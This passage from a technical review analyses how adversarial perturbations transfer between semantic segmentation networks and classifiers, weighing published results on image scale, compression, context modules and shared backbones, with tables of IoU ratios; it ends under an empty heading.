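An accuracy of 90% corresponds to an mIoU of 82%, and an accuracy of 50% to an mIoU of 33%, because mIoU counts every mistake twice, once as a missing example of the true class and once as an extra example of the wrong one. A classifier at 50% accuracy has therefore been damaged more than a segmentation network at 50% mIoU.

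The formula gives only a rough conversion, because a perturbation too weak to change a classifier's label for an image can still change a segmentation network's labels for some of its pixels.

### Untargeted transfer among ImageNet classifiers

Recent measurements cast doubt on the usual contrast, in which attacks transfer between classifiers but not between segmentation networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings: 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, ten steps and usually a ResNet-50 surrogate. Plain iterative FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of the images and seven other classifiers on between 7.5% and 36.5%.

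The table gives the percentage of images that each target still labelled correctly. For the plain attack, it also gives the result converted to mIoU by the formula above. MI-FGSM is the plain attack with momentum. MEF looks for perturbations around which the loss stays nearly constant, and it was the best of the methods that change only how the attack computes and uses gradients.

| Target classifier | Iterative FGSM | Converted to mIoU | MI-FGSM | MEF |
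|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 63.5 | 47 | 42.1 | 4.7 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 66.4 | 50 | 46.6 | 5.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 82.3 | 70 | 62.6 | 8.6 |
| Swin | 84.3 | 73 | 71.9 | 11.7 |
| Visformer | 85.6 | 75 | 73.8 | 11.3 |
| PiT | 88.3 | 79 | 77.5 | 19.2 |
| ViT | 92.5 | 86 | 85.5 | 31.6 |

The last four targets are transformers. Even with the conversion, plain iterative attacks leave these classifiers at 47 to 86%. In the Pascal VOC tables, PGD from ResNet-50 surrogates, using half the budget, leaves targets with other backbones at 41 to 87%.

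VGG-16 allows a closer comparison because it is also the backbone of the FCN in several segmentation studies. Wang and colleagues' plain attack from ResNet-50 left the VGG-16 classifier at a converted 47%. He and colleagues' attack from a ResNet-50 surrogate left the VGG-16 FCN at 87%, and Park and colleagues' attacks left it at 76 and 78%. Gu and colleagues' results work out at 64% from a PSPNet and 38% from a DeepLabv3. Four of the five segmentation figures are above the classifier's, so segmentation attacks may transfer somewhat less well for this pair of backbones. However, the classifier attack had twice the budget, and the segmentation figures span 49 points, which is more than most of them differ from the classifier's.

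The choice of attack matters more than any of this. MEF reduced the VGG-16 classifier's accuracy from 63.5% to 4.7% without a larger budget, and the strongest attack in the benchmark, which applies random transformations and perturbations during the computation, fooled all seven targets on more than 90% of the images. Classifier attacks are known for transferring well in large part because researchers have spent years designing them to transfer, and a plain PGD baseline on segmentation networks does not benefit from that work.

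### Gu and colleagues' counterclaim

Gu and colleagues matched their attacks more closely than Xiao and colleagues did. They attacked ImageNet classifiers that correspond to common segmentation backbones, using 10,000 validation images, and then attacked segmentation networks built on those backbones. Both attacks were untargeted and used the same step size and the same budget of about 8. Because they measured accuracy for the classifiers and mIoU for the segmentation networks, their comparison shows how transfer changes with the number of attack steps in each task, but not which task has the stronger transfer.

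Their results below are IoU ratios, in percent, for the plain attack on segmentation networks. A dash marks a target with the same backbone as the surrogate.

| Dataset | Surrogate | FCN8s VGG-16 | PSPNet ResNet-50 | PSPNet ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3 ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | FCN8s VGG-16 | – | 38 | 51 | 41 | 51 |
| Pascal VOC | PSPNet ResNet-50 | 64 | – | 47 | – | 48 |
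| Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | 38 | – | 28 | – | 28 |
| Cityscapes | FCN8s VGG-16 | – | 28 | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet ResNet-50 | 41 | – | 38 | – | 41 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3 ResNet-50 | 37 | – | 34 | – | 35 |

Gu and colleagues chose the number of steps that worked best on the targets, 1,000 for the FCN and 5 for the ResNet networks. A real attacker could not do that without access to the target, so the results somewhat favour the attack. Even so, most of the Pascal VOC targets kept between a third and two thirds of their score, while the surrogates kept less than 7%.

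The results of Gu and colleagues largely agree with those of the studies that called transfer difficult. In all of them, a plain attack loses much of its strength when the backbone changes. Gu and colleagues call transfer easy mainly because of a modified attack that resizes the image at random during the computation. With an FCN as the surrogate, this attack cut the mIoU of a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 from 78.17 to 9.69, or 12% of its original value, whereas the plain attack left 41%. Their claim is about how much damage the best available attack can do, and it can be tested by running the attack on other networks.

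The results of Gu and colleagues conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues mostly because the two groups measure transfer differently. Gu and colleagues count a perturbation that leaves a target network at 28% of its mIoU as strong transfer. In Xiao and colleagues' Hello Kitty experiment, the same perturbation would count as no transfer unless the cat appeared in the target's output. The baseline also matters, since an IoU ratio of 50% looks weak next to a white-box result but is quite strong next to what a plain attack achieves between ImageNet classifiers.

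Like the transfer tables, these comparisons leave open whether networks with separately trained backbones share weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues may have used such networks, but they scored them on the attacker's label map, and Gu and colleagues' backbones may have started from the same weights. In October 2025, Song and colleagues still wrote that existing attacks transfer poorly between segmentation networks. They attributed this to how these networks use context and to differences between the features that the surrogate and target learn.

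## Experiments that rescale or alter the image the target sees

The transfer tables compare networks that differ in many ways at once. A cleaner experiment keeps one trained network and changes only the image it receives. The attacker computes a perturbation at one size, and the same network then labels a shrunken copy of the attacked image. If the perturbation stops working, the change of size must be responsible. Arnab and colleagues ran this experiment in 2017. Gu and colleagues later extended the idea to transfer between networks. They argued that segmentation networks recognise objects at different scales, so a perturbation fitted to one network's scale does not fit another's.

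### Why resizing weakens a perturbation

Shrinking an image usually replaces each group of neighbouring pixels with their average, and averaging removes fine patterns. Take a patch of 4 × 4 pixels and a budget of 8, and shrink the patch to half size by averaging each 2 × 2 block. A checkerboard perturbation disappears completely, because every block contains two values of +8 and two of −8:

$$\begin{pmatrix}+8&-8&+8&-8\\-8&+8&-8&+8\\+8&-8&+8&-8\\-8&+8&-8&+8\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

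A smoother perturbation, with +8 on the left half and −8 on the right, keeps its full strength:

$$\begin{pmatrix}+8&+8&-8&-8\\+8&+8&-8&-8\\+8&+8&-8&-8\\+8&+8&-8&-8\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}+8&-8\\+8&-8\end{pmatrix}$$

Both perturbations change every pixel by the full budget, so they are equally large by any measure of size. With resizing methods that keep every second pixel instead of averaging, as some do, the checkerboard would become a uniform +8, a faint brightening that is also nothing like the pattern the attacker computed.

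Random noise falls between the two cases. If each pixel is +8 or −8 with equal chance, the average of four pixels has a typical size of 4, half the original. Guo, Lin and colleagues derived the general rule for perturbations that contain fine and coarse patterns in equal measure in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026). Shrinking the image by a factor $s$ in each direction leaves $1/s^2$ of the perturbation's energy (its mean square), so its typical size falls to $1/s$ of the original. They studied perturbations meant to spoil the output of image editors, which alter a photograph according to a written instruction. On 2-megapixel photographs, a perturbation computed at full size changed the edit by 0.157 on a perceptual distance scale. The change fell to 0.077 when they shrank the photograph by a factor of 2 and to 0.044 at a factor of 3, close to the predicted half and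 third.

The rule is only a rough guide for segmentation. Gu and colleagues noticed that perturbations made on segmentation networks form visible patterns, while those made on classifiers look random, so the two may differ in their mix of fine and coarse detail.

Resizing also changes the scale of the patterns that survive it. The stripes in the smooth example shrank from two pixels wide to one. A convolutional filter has a fixed size in pixels, commonly 3 × 3, so it responds differently to the two versions. Convolutional networks are not scale-invariant, and this affects clean images too. With the same weights, the DeepLabv2 network that Arnab and colleagues tested had a clean mIoU of 73.3 at full size, 71.9 at 75% and 67.8 at 50%. The loss is modest, probably because the training photographs contain objects of many sizes. A perturbation computed at a single size has not been fitted to other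 sizes in this way.

### Arnab and colleagues' scale experiment

DeepLabv2, the 2016 version of DeepLab, runs the image through the same weights at 50%, 75% and 100% of full size, enlarges the three predictions to a common size and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. This let Arnab and colleagues attack and test each scale of a ResNet-101 DeepLabv2 separately, as well as the combined multiscale network. Their other targets were a DeepLabv2 with a VGG-16 backbone and two FCN8s networks, with VGG-16 and ResNet-101 backbones, all trained only at full size.

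The experiments used a reduced Pascal VOC validation set of 346 images and a perturbation budget of 8. The two attacks were single-step FGSM and the paper's targeted iterative attack, which took ten steps of size 1 towards the least likely class. The table gives IoU ratios in percent.

| Attack | Surrogate | DeepLabv2 50% | DeepLabv2 75% | DeepLabv2 100% | DeepLabv2 multiscale | DeepLabv2 VGG-16 | FCN8s VGG-16 | FCN8s ResNet-101 |
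|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | DeepLabv2 50% | 18.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| Iterative | DeepLabv2 75% | 92.0 | 17.9 | 79.0 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| Iterative | DeepLabv2 100% | 96.9 | 89.9 | 15.5 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 84.9 | 80.3 |
| Iterative | DeepLabv2 multiscale | 20.0 | 20.4 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 80.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| FGSM | DeepLabv2 50% | 37.3 | 85.5 | 93.6 | 83.7 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
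| FGSM | DeepLabv2 75% | 70.5 | 39.7 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| FGSM | DeepLabv2 100% | 84.8 | 62.2 | 37.7 | 62.3 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| FGSM | DeepLabv2 multiscale | 60.3 | 50.8 | 37.2 | 53.1 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 63.1 |

An iterative perturbation computed at full scale reduced DeepLabv2 to 15.5% of its clean score. When the same weights processed the perturbed image at 75% scale, the ratio was 89.9%, and at 50% scale it was 96.9%. A perturbation computed on a network can therefore barely affect that same network when it processes the image at a different size.

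Loss of strength alone cannot explain failures this complete. If the resizing averaged neighbouring pixels and the perturbation behaved like random noise, the 50% copy would carry it at half strength, comparable to a budget of 4. A fresh attack with a budget of 4 left the full-scale network at 29%. Even a budget of 0.25, usually too small to change any pixel value after rounding, left it at 92%, and the resized perturbation did less damage than that. The comparison is rough because Arnab and colleagues fitted each smaller attack to the network at its own size. That difference also explains the failures, because the resized pattern no longer fits the filters.

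The result is even clearer in the opposite direction, where a perturbation made at 50% scale left the full-scale network at 100.0%. No shrinking averages that perturbation away, yet it does no damage. Image editors behave differently. Guo and colleagues computed a protection on one-megapixel copies of much larger photographs, and it worked best when the editor received a copy larger than one megapixel, because editors respond mostly to coarse patterns. Their analysis explains the averaging well, but it can't replace measurements on segmentation networks.

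Arnab and colleagues connect their result to an experiment by Lu and colleagues on printed traffic signs. A sign made from photographs taken half a metre away fooled an object detector from that distance but not from one and a half metres, and a sign made for the longer distance failed at the shorter one.

Attacking all three scales of DeepLabv2 together removes the problem within that network. The resulting perturbation left 16.8 to 20.4% at every scale and did nearly as much damage as an attack made for that scale alone. The scales are branches of the attacked network, so all three results are white-box. They show that one perturbation can work at three sizes at once, but Arnab and colleagues did not test a size that the attack had left out, such as 60% or 150%.

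### From scales to networks

The multiscale perturbation did only slightly more damage to the other networks than the full-scale one, which suggests that mismatched scales are not the main obstacle to transfer between networks. For FCN8s with VGG-16, the ratio was 84.9% under the full-scale perturbation, 78.5% under the multiscale one and 15.2% under an attack made directly on that network. For FCN8s with ResNet-101, the figures were 80.3%, 74.1% and 26.4%. Fitting several scales closed about a tenth of the gap to the white-box result in both cases, compared with 97% for transfer between the scales of DeepLabv2. With FGSM, the multiscale perturbation improved on the full-scale one by less than half a point on either FCN.

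Scale mismatch therefore explains failed transfer between scales of one network far better than failed transfer between networks. Between networks, a bad choice of scale can remove the little transfer that occurs even at better scales. Perturbations made at 50% scale were nearly harmless to all three of the other targets, leaving them at 98 to 99%, while those made at 75% or 100% left them at 80 to 88%.

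Gu and colleagues describe a broader mismatch. Two networks may receive images of the same size and still respond to objects at different scales, because one has dilated convolutions or pooling that the other lacks. Arnab and colleagues' results also count against this explanation, though less directly. Their multiscale perturbation worked when objects appeared at full, three-quarter and half size, so it should tolerate a moderate difference in the object size the target responds to best, yet FCN8s still kept most of its score. However, none of the three scales enlarged the objects, and Gu and colleagues' own attack, which resizes the image at random at each step, transferred much better than Arnab and colleagues' perturbation.

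The result for FCN8s with ResNet-101 is also odd because the network has the same type of backbone as the surrogate, and Jia and colleagues found that attacks lost almost no strength between networks that share a backbone. Their PGD attack was untargeted and took more and larger steps, and their networks may have started from the same weights. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. Arnab and colleagues' results for untargeted iterative attacks do not include this network.

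The iterative attack in the table was targeted, so its results might not fully apply to ordinary PGD. Arnab and colleagues found the same pattern with an untargeted iterative attack. A perturbation made at full scale left 18.6% at full scale, 88.6% at 75% scale and 97.0% at 50% scale. The multiscale perturbation was weaker than its targeted counterpart, leaving 22.0 to 39.2% across the scales, and it again gained little on FCN8s with VGG-16, at 82.0% against 86.0%.

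The researchers also repeated the experiment with FCN8s as the surrogate. This network had never trained on several scales, so they ran it at three sizes and merged the outputs. The targeted perturbation made at full scale left 15.3% at full scale, 77.8% at 75% and 96.9% at 50%, while the multiscale one left 17.5 to 21.9%. The sensitivity to scale therefore does not come from DeepLabv2's unusual training. However, the two designs date from 2014 and 2016 and have purely convolutional backbones. Transformers process images differently, so these experiments do not establish how a modern transformer segmenter would behave.

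### Gu and colleagues' fixed-scale test

Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer networks. They computed untargeted perturbations at full scale, then ran the surrogate at 50%, 75% and 100%, and with several scales merged. They report mIoU but give no clean scores for the smaller scales, so I estimated the IoU ratios below, assuming that clean scores fall with image size in the same proportion as Arnab and colleagues found for FCN8s and, for PSPNet, DeepLabv2. I also assumed that the images came from Pascal VOC. This fits the scores, because this PSPNet reaches only 64.9 on clean Cityscapes images at full size, barely more than it kept under attack at half size.

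| Network | 50% | 75% | 100% | Merged scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8s VGG-16 | 50.74 (83%) | 10.67 (16%) | 0.97 (1%) | 1.07 (2%) |
| PSPNet ResNet-50 | 64.0 (88%) | 56.11 (73%) | 2.17 (3%) | 6.52 (8%) |

The failure at 50% scale agrees with Arnab and colleagues' results. At 75%, the two studies differ sharply on FCN8s, with an estimated 16% in Gu and colleagues' study and 75 to 78% in Arnab and colleagues'. Attack length is a likely reason. Gu and colleagues attacked FCN8s with 1,000 steps in their main experiments, while Arnab and colleagues used ten steps, each less than half as large. Gu and colleagues don't state the number of steps for their scale test, and it may differ from the main experiments because the white-box scores are slightly different. If attack length is the reason, scale sensitivity depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation as well as on the network.

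The two studies also got different results with multiscale inference, which means running the network on several resized copies of the image and merging the predictions. It was a strong defence in Arnab and colleagues' experiment, where the perturbation made at full scale left the multiscale DeepLabv2 at 91.9%. It hardly helped in Gu and colleagues' experiment, where the PSPNet kept most of its score at 50% and 75% scale but the merged prediction scored 6.52. If the merge used the same three scales, the full-scale prediction must have outweighed two mostly correct ones. An untargeted attack with many strong steps can make a network extremely confident in wrong labels, and a confident prediction dominates whether the merge takes the maximum or the average. This would explain the different results, but it is untested.

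*SAM3 Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes multiscale inference as a standard technique and applies it to a segmenter whose image encoder accepts only one input size. The method rescales the whole image, cuts it into overlapping windows of 1008 × 1008 pixels and averages the predictions over the scales. An attacked image would therefore reach the network at several sizes, even though the network's input size is fixed.

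### JPEG compression, blur and colour changes

Arnab and colleagues also altered attacked images in four ways other than rescaling before their multiscale DeepLabv2, which had a clean mIoU of 73.9, processed them. They computed the perturbations with the same targeted iterative attack, using a budget of 8 and no knowledge of the alteration. They drew the strength of each alteration at random for every image.

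| Change to the attacked image | Range | mIoU | IoU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.5 | 21% |
| Greyscale | random weights for the three colour channels | 25.2 | 34% |
| Colour jitter | up to 30 units either way per pixel, in hue, saturation and brightness | 33.5 | 45% |
| Gaussian blur | width from 0 to 2 pixels | 43.5 | 59% |
| JPEG compression | quality from 50 to 100% | 47.7 | 65% |

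These changes lowered the score on clean images by at most about 2%, and each restored a substantial part of the score on attacked images. JPEG and blur, which remove fine detail, helped most, as the averaging example suggests. Greyscale conversion and colour jitter also weakened the perturbation, although they do not change the size of any pattern. Arnab and colleagues concluded that JPEG compression is one of many changes to which these networks are not invariant, whereas earlier researchers had thought it was special because it moved an attacked image back towards natural images. Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker allowed for the change in advance.

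This test uses the same network as surrogate and target, so it measures how fragile a perturbation is and provides evidence about transfer between networks only by analogy. A perturbation that loses much of its effect after mild compression depends on fine details of how one network responds to one exact image. Switching to a network with different weights would change those details at least as much as compression does.

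Blurring also helps separate the two effects of resizing, since it removes fine patterns without changing the size of any object. Xiao and colleagues blurred their Hello Kitty images, which they called scaling, with Gaussian filters of width 0.5, 3 and 5. At widths 3 and 5, Hello Kitty vanished from the segmentation, although they had trained the networks to cope with changes of scale. Again, they had not designed the attack to withstand the blur. The correct labels did not necessarily return when Hello Kitty vanished, and blurring at those widths also removes real detail from a street scene.

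Perturbations were less fragile in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (Kapoor, Bär and colleagues, 2020). On Cityscapes, JPEG compression, a newer variant of JPEG, a median filter and a reduction in the number of colour levels each improved mIoU only marginally, averaged over several attacks, on an FCN with VGG-16 and on ICNet, a fast network that processes the image at three resolutions. Averaging similar patches of the image gained 5.8 points on ICNet but 0.6 on the FCN. These treatments were mostly milder than Arnab and colleagues', with JPEG quality fixed at 90 and a 3 × 3 pixel median filter, and some of the attacks had budgets as high as 40. The 32-point gain from JPEG in Arnab and colleagues' test should not be expected in general.

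Kapoor and colleagues also examined the spatial frequencies in the perturbations. Perturbations made on ICNet had a grid-shaped frequency pattern and those made on the FCN a box-shaped one, and the patterns hardly varied with the image, the type of attack, the budget or the number of steps. Replacing the interpolation method at the six places where ICNet resizes its features changed the pattern, and smoother methods weakened the grid. A network's internal resizing therefore affects the perturbations computed from it, even when every network receives images of the same size. Arnab and colleagues and Gu and colleagues rescaled the input, which does not test the effect of differences in internal resizing. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure whether a perturbation made on one version of ICNet transfers less well to a version with different interpolation.

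## Experiments on dilated convolutions and context modules

Segmentation networks differ in how they collect information from the rest of the image when labeling a pixel. PSPNet averages features over large regions, DeepLab samples features at wide intervals, and a plain FCN does neither. If these designs make networks depend on different parts of an image, a perturbation fitted to one network may have little effect on another.

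### Dilation, ASPP and pyramid pooling

An ordinary 3 × 3 filter combines nine neighbouring positions in a grid of features. Dilation spreads the same nine weights apart. At dilation rate $r$ there are $r-1$ unused positions between neighbouring weights, so a filter with $k$ weights along each side spans

$$k + (k-1)(r-1)$$

positions in each direction. Rate 1 is the ordinary filter. For a 3 × 3 filter:

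| Rate | Span | Positions inside the span | Positions the filter uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 | 169 | 9 |
| 12 | 3 + 2 × 11 = 25 | 625 | 9 |
| 18 | 3 + 2 × 17 = 37 | 1,369 | 9 |

Rates 6, 12 and 18 are the common choice for ASPP, according to *Resolution-Aware Design of Atrous Rates for Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2023), and designers double them for networks that shrink the image less. If the network keeps one grid position for every 16 pixels, opposite outer weights at rate 18 are 36 positions, or 576 pixels, apart. A 513 × 513 image gives a 33 × 33 grid, so this filter never fits inside it, and at the centre of the image all eight outer weights fall outside the grid.

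The ASPP module in *DynSegNet* (2025), a network that marks haemorrhages in photographs of the retina, has five parallel branches: four convolutions with dilation rates 1, 6, 12 and 18, and an average over the whole grid. The three widest filters share their centre position, so together they use 25 of the 1,369 positions in their combined span.

Pyramid pooling, PSPNet's context module, uses every position. On a 60 × 60 grid, its largest region covers all 3,600 positions and its smallest regions cover 10 × 10 each. Its four levels give 1 + 4 + 9 + 36 = 50 averages per feature. Every position in a region counts equally, so an average does not depend on where in the region a feature occurred.

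An attacker could exploit the two modules in different ways. Many small changes that push a feature in the same direction will shift a regional average, while ASPP's dilated branches respond to changes at particular spaced positions. This difference is limited because an attack on the per-pixel loss covers the whole image, and nearly every position is a sampling point for some other pixel. Still, the choice of module affects which pixels matter. *Resolution-Aware Design* found that ASPP gives a specific pattern to a network's effective receptive field, the area of the image that actually influences a prediction.

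If networks that gather context differently are fooled by different patterns, perturbations should transfer poorly between networks with different context modules, even when the networks share a backbone, and better between networks with the same module, even when the backbones differ. Much of the evidence for this hypothesis comes from attacks on one network at a time, so it tests neither prediction.

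### Labels on overlapping crops

If a network labels the same pixels differently in two overlapping crops of an image, the difference must come from the surrounding pixels in each crop or from how the shared pixels line up with the network's internal grid. Xiao and colleagues used this idea to detect attacked images. They took a random 512 × 512 pixel crop and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so the two shared roughly 77 to 88% of their area. They ran the network on both crops and computed the mIoU between the two sets of labels in the overlap, which requires no true labels.

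On clean images the two sets of labels largely agreed, and the disagreements that Xiao and colleagues mapped were concentrated at object edges. On images attacked with DAG or Houdini, the labels disagreed widely. They scored the detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. With five or more pairs of crops per image, the AUC was close to 100%. It barely fell when the attacker knew about the test and computed the perturbation on random crops as well as on the whole image.

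The effect of these perturbations therefore depends on more than the pixels being labelled, which fits the hypothesis. But because the test compares a network with itself, it shows only that the perturbation is sensitive to a change of context, not that two networks use context differently. Some of the disagreement may also be unrelated to context, since a shift that is not a multiple of the network's grid spacing changes how the pixels line up with the grid.

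A later experiment casts doubt on whether context modules cause the disagreement. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) applies the crop test to a plain FCN, PSPNet, and PSANet and DANet, whose attention layers let every position use information from every other. Against perturbations that covered the whole image, the AUC was 1.00 for the FCN and 0.89 to 0.90 for the other three. If context modules were responsible, attacks on the FCN should have been the hardest to detect. However, the perturbations on the FCN were larger, with a maximum change of 0.10 on a 0 to 1 scale, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 on the others.

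The AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.71 against perturbations confined to part of the image. Nakka and Salzmann attribute this to the label maps that local attacks produce, which are about as consistent as those of clean images. The near-perfect scores of Xiao and colleagues therefore apply to attacks that, like theirs, replace the entire label map.

Xiao and colleagues' own transfer experiment also fits the hypothesis poorly. Their three copies of DRN-D-22 had the same arrangement of dilated convolutions, yet adversarial examples made for one copy rarely produced the attacker's label map on another, so the network's design cannot explain the failure. If different models capture spatial context differently, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, the difference here would have to lie in the weights each copy learned.

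### Removing the background

Song and colleagues argue that context protects objects from perturbations. A network segments a motorcycle more reliably when someone is riding it, and it can use the rider to correct a damaged prediction for the motorcycle. They call this dependence between objects tight coupling and expect it to be weaker in classifiers.

The SegTrans paper tested the idea by removing the background from the images and measuring its attack's success after each step. On both Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, the attack succeeded clearly more often without the background. Example images attacked with plain PGD showed the same effect.

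This comparison has a problem with its baseline. Removing the background makes even clean images harder to segment, because the network loses the context that is supposed to protect it. A drop in mIoU measured from the score on complete images would therefore include damage that the perturbation did not cause. Removing the background also makes the attack easier, because background makes up about three quarters of the pixels on Pascal VOC, and without it the attack has far fewer predictions to change at once.

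Song and colleagues ran one control on the black areas that SegTrans leaves around selected parts of an image. Perturbations computed from an entirely black image lowered the target's mIoU by 2.76 points, about as much as random noise did (2.53 points). Black areas therefore contribute almost nothing to the perturbation. The control does not measure how much worse a clean object is segmented when black surrounds it, which the background comparison needs.

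Even if the result holds, tight coupling explains why a segmentation network might withstand an imperfect perturbation, but not why two such networks would have different weaknesses. For that, Song and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a network's output. The heat maps of FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabv1 and DeepLabv3+ highlighted different regions of the same image. This evidence is closer to what the hypothesis claims, but it comes from example images, and these four architectures share most of their weaknesses when they share a backbone.

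### Perturbing one region to change another

Nakka and Salzmann measured how far a perturbation's influence reaches. They perturbed only the static parts of a street scene, such as road, buildings and sky, and tried to make the network relabel moving objects, such as cars and people, as the nearest static class. They tested the attack on 150 half-resolution Cityscapes images with large vehicles. They ran PGD for up to 100 steps, stopping once 90% of the moving-object pixels had taken the target label.

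They then kept the perturbation at least a given distance from every moving object. The table shows the percentage of moving-object pixels that took the attacker's label.

| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

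The FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all have ResNet-50 backbones, so the difference between 2% and more than 70% at 50 pixels most likely comes from the context modules. The DRN, which has dilated convolutions but no separate context module, falls between the FCN and the others, though it also has a different backbone.

These perturbations were far above the usual budget. At distances of 50 pixels or more, the largest change to a pixel value was between 64 and 120 on a 0 to 255 scale. With a budget of about 2.6 and no minimum distance, the ranking was similar: the attack succeeded on 29% of the pixels for the FCN, 56% for the DRN, 79% for DANet and 85% for both PSPNet and PSANet.

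Nakka and Salzmann found differences among the context modules. They learned a single patch for each network from 100 images and placed it at the centre of 400 others. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed the labels of 4% of the pixels for the FCN, 11% for PSPNet and 60% for PSANet. When the patch covered 9% of the image, the figures were 18%, 83% and 90%.

This is the best evidence that context modules change what a network is vulnerable to. It also complicates the account of Song and colleagues, in which context protects an object, though both can be true. Context may help correct a damaged prediction if it is intact or carries a perturbation fitted to another network, but it can spread the damage if the perturbation was fitted to the network under attack.

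All of these attacks were white-box, and Nakka and Salzmann did not measure transfer. Their results do suggest, however, that perturbations should transfer better from FCN to PSPNet than in the opposite direction. A perturbation made on an FCN has to work mostly through nearby pixels, which affect every kind of network. One made on a PSPNet can also work through distant pixels, which hardly affect an FCN.

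### Networks that share a backbone

The shared-backbone results of Gu and colleagues contradict both consequences of the hypothesis. On Pascal VOC, perturbations made on a PSPNet with ResNet-50 reduced a DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 from 78.17 to 6.57 mIoU, although DeepLabv3 uses ASPP instead of pyramid pooling. The same perturbations reduced a PSPNet with ResNet-101, which has the same context module as the surrogate, only from 79.11 to 37.06 mIoU. The table gives IoU ratios in percent for five-step attacks on both ResNet-50 surrogates.

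| Dataset | Surrogate | Itself | Other module, ResNet-50 | Same module, ResNet-101 | Other module, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | PSPNet | 6 | 8 | 47 | 48 |
| Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3 | 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet | 5 | 8 | 38 | 41 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3 | 6 | 7 | 35 | 34 |

Changing only the context module raised the ratio by less than 3 points, while changing only the backbone raised it by 24 to 40. Once the backbone had changed, keeping the surrogate's module made almost no difference. The pattern was the same in Jia and colleagues' four networks, which form a similar grid of architectures and backbones.

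PSPNet and DeepLabv3 both have context modules, so they may be too alike for a fair test. Song and colleagues' results include two architectures without one, FCN and DeepLabv1. The next table converts their SegTrans results on Pascal VOC to IoU ratios. A caption in the paper labels these numbers as adversarial mIoU, but they match the drops in mIoU reported elsewhere in the paper. All surrogates have ResNet-50 backbones.

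| Surrogate | FCN ResNet-50 | DeepLabv1 ResNet-50 | PSPNet ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3+ ResNet-50 | Surrogate's architecture with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| DeepLabv1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| PSPNet | 11 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 12 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 22 |

Every architecture was highly vulnerable to perturbations made on any other architecture with the same backbone. The difference between changing the architecture and changing the backbone was larger with MobileNet surrogates. Targets with a different architecture but the same MobileNet backbone were left at 1 to 17%, while targets with the same architecture but a ResNet-50 backbone were left at 32 to 58%.

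The predicted asymmetry appeared. Perturbations from the FCN left PSPNet at 2%, while those from PSPNet left the FCN at 11%. This effect is small compared with that of the backbone, and some of it arises because the PSPNet surrogate's perturbations were weaker even against PSPNet itself, which they left at 7%.

Sharing a context module with the target gave surrogates no advantage across backbones either. The FCN was the most effective of the four ResNet-50 surrogates against a PSPNet with ResNet-101, leaving the target at 18%, compared with 22% for the PSPNet surrogate. On Cityscapes, the FCN, DeepLabv1 and PSPNet surrogates all left this target at about 14%.

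The scale experiment by Arnab and colleagues includes an older comparison of the same kind. Perturbations made on DeepLabv2 with ResNet-101 at full scale did no more damage to DeepLabv2 with VGG-16, which shares the surrogate's ASPP module, than to FCN8s with VGG-16, which shares neither that module nor the backbone.

### Shared weights as the likelier cause

A shared backbone probably helps adversarial examples transfer because of its pretrained weights. Two ResNet-50 networks that started from the same ImageNet classifier can keep similar features beneath different context modules, and some parts may not change at all during training. For example, Arnab and colleagues kept the ImageNet model's normalisation statistics fixed when they trained their PSPNet, and describe this as common practice.

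Gu and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and their experiments cannot separate the effect of shared weights from that of a shared backbone design. But ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have very similar designs. They use the same kinds of blocks and differ only in one of their four stages, which has 6 blocks in ResNet-50 and 23 in ResNet-101. It would be surprising if this difference in depth mattered so much more than replacing pyramid pooling with ASPP. The two backbones do, however, have unrelated weights, because they come from separate training runs. Xiao and colleagues' result also fits this explanation, since their copies shared a design but not their starting weights, although they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the attacker's label map.

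Arnab and colleagues' FCN8s with ResNet-101 fits less well, since it kept most of its score despite having the same type of backbone as the surrogate. The attack settings differed, but long training may also be responsible. Their Pascal VOC training set had about 70,000 images with the additional annotations, and training on it may have moved the weights of the two networks apart. Nobody has tested this directly.

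### Changing one component at a time

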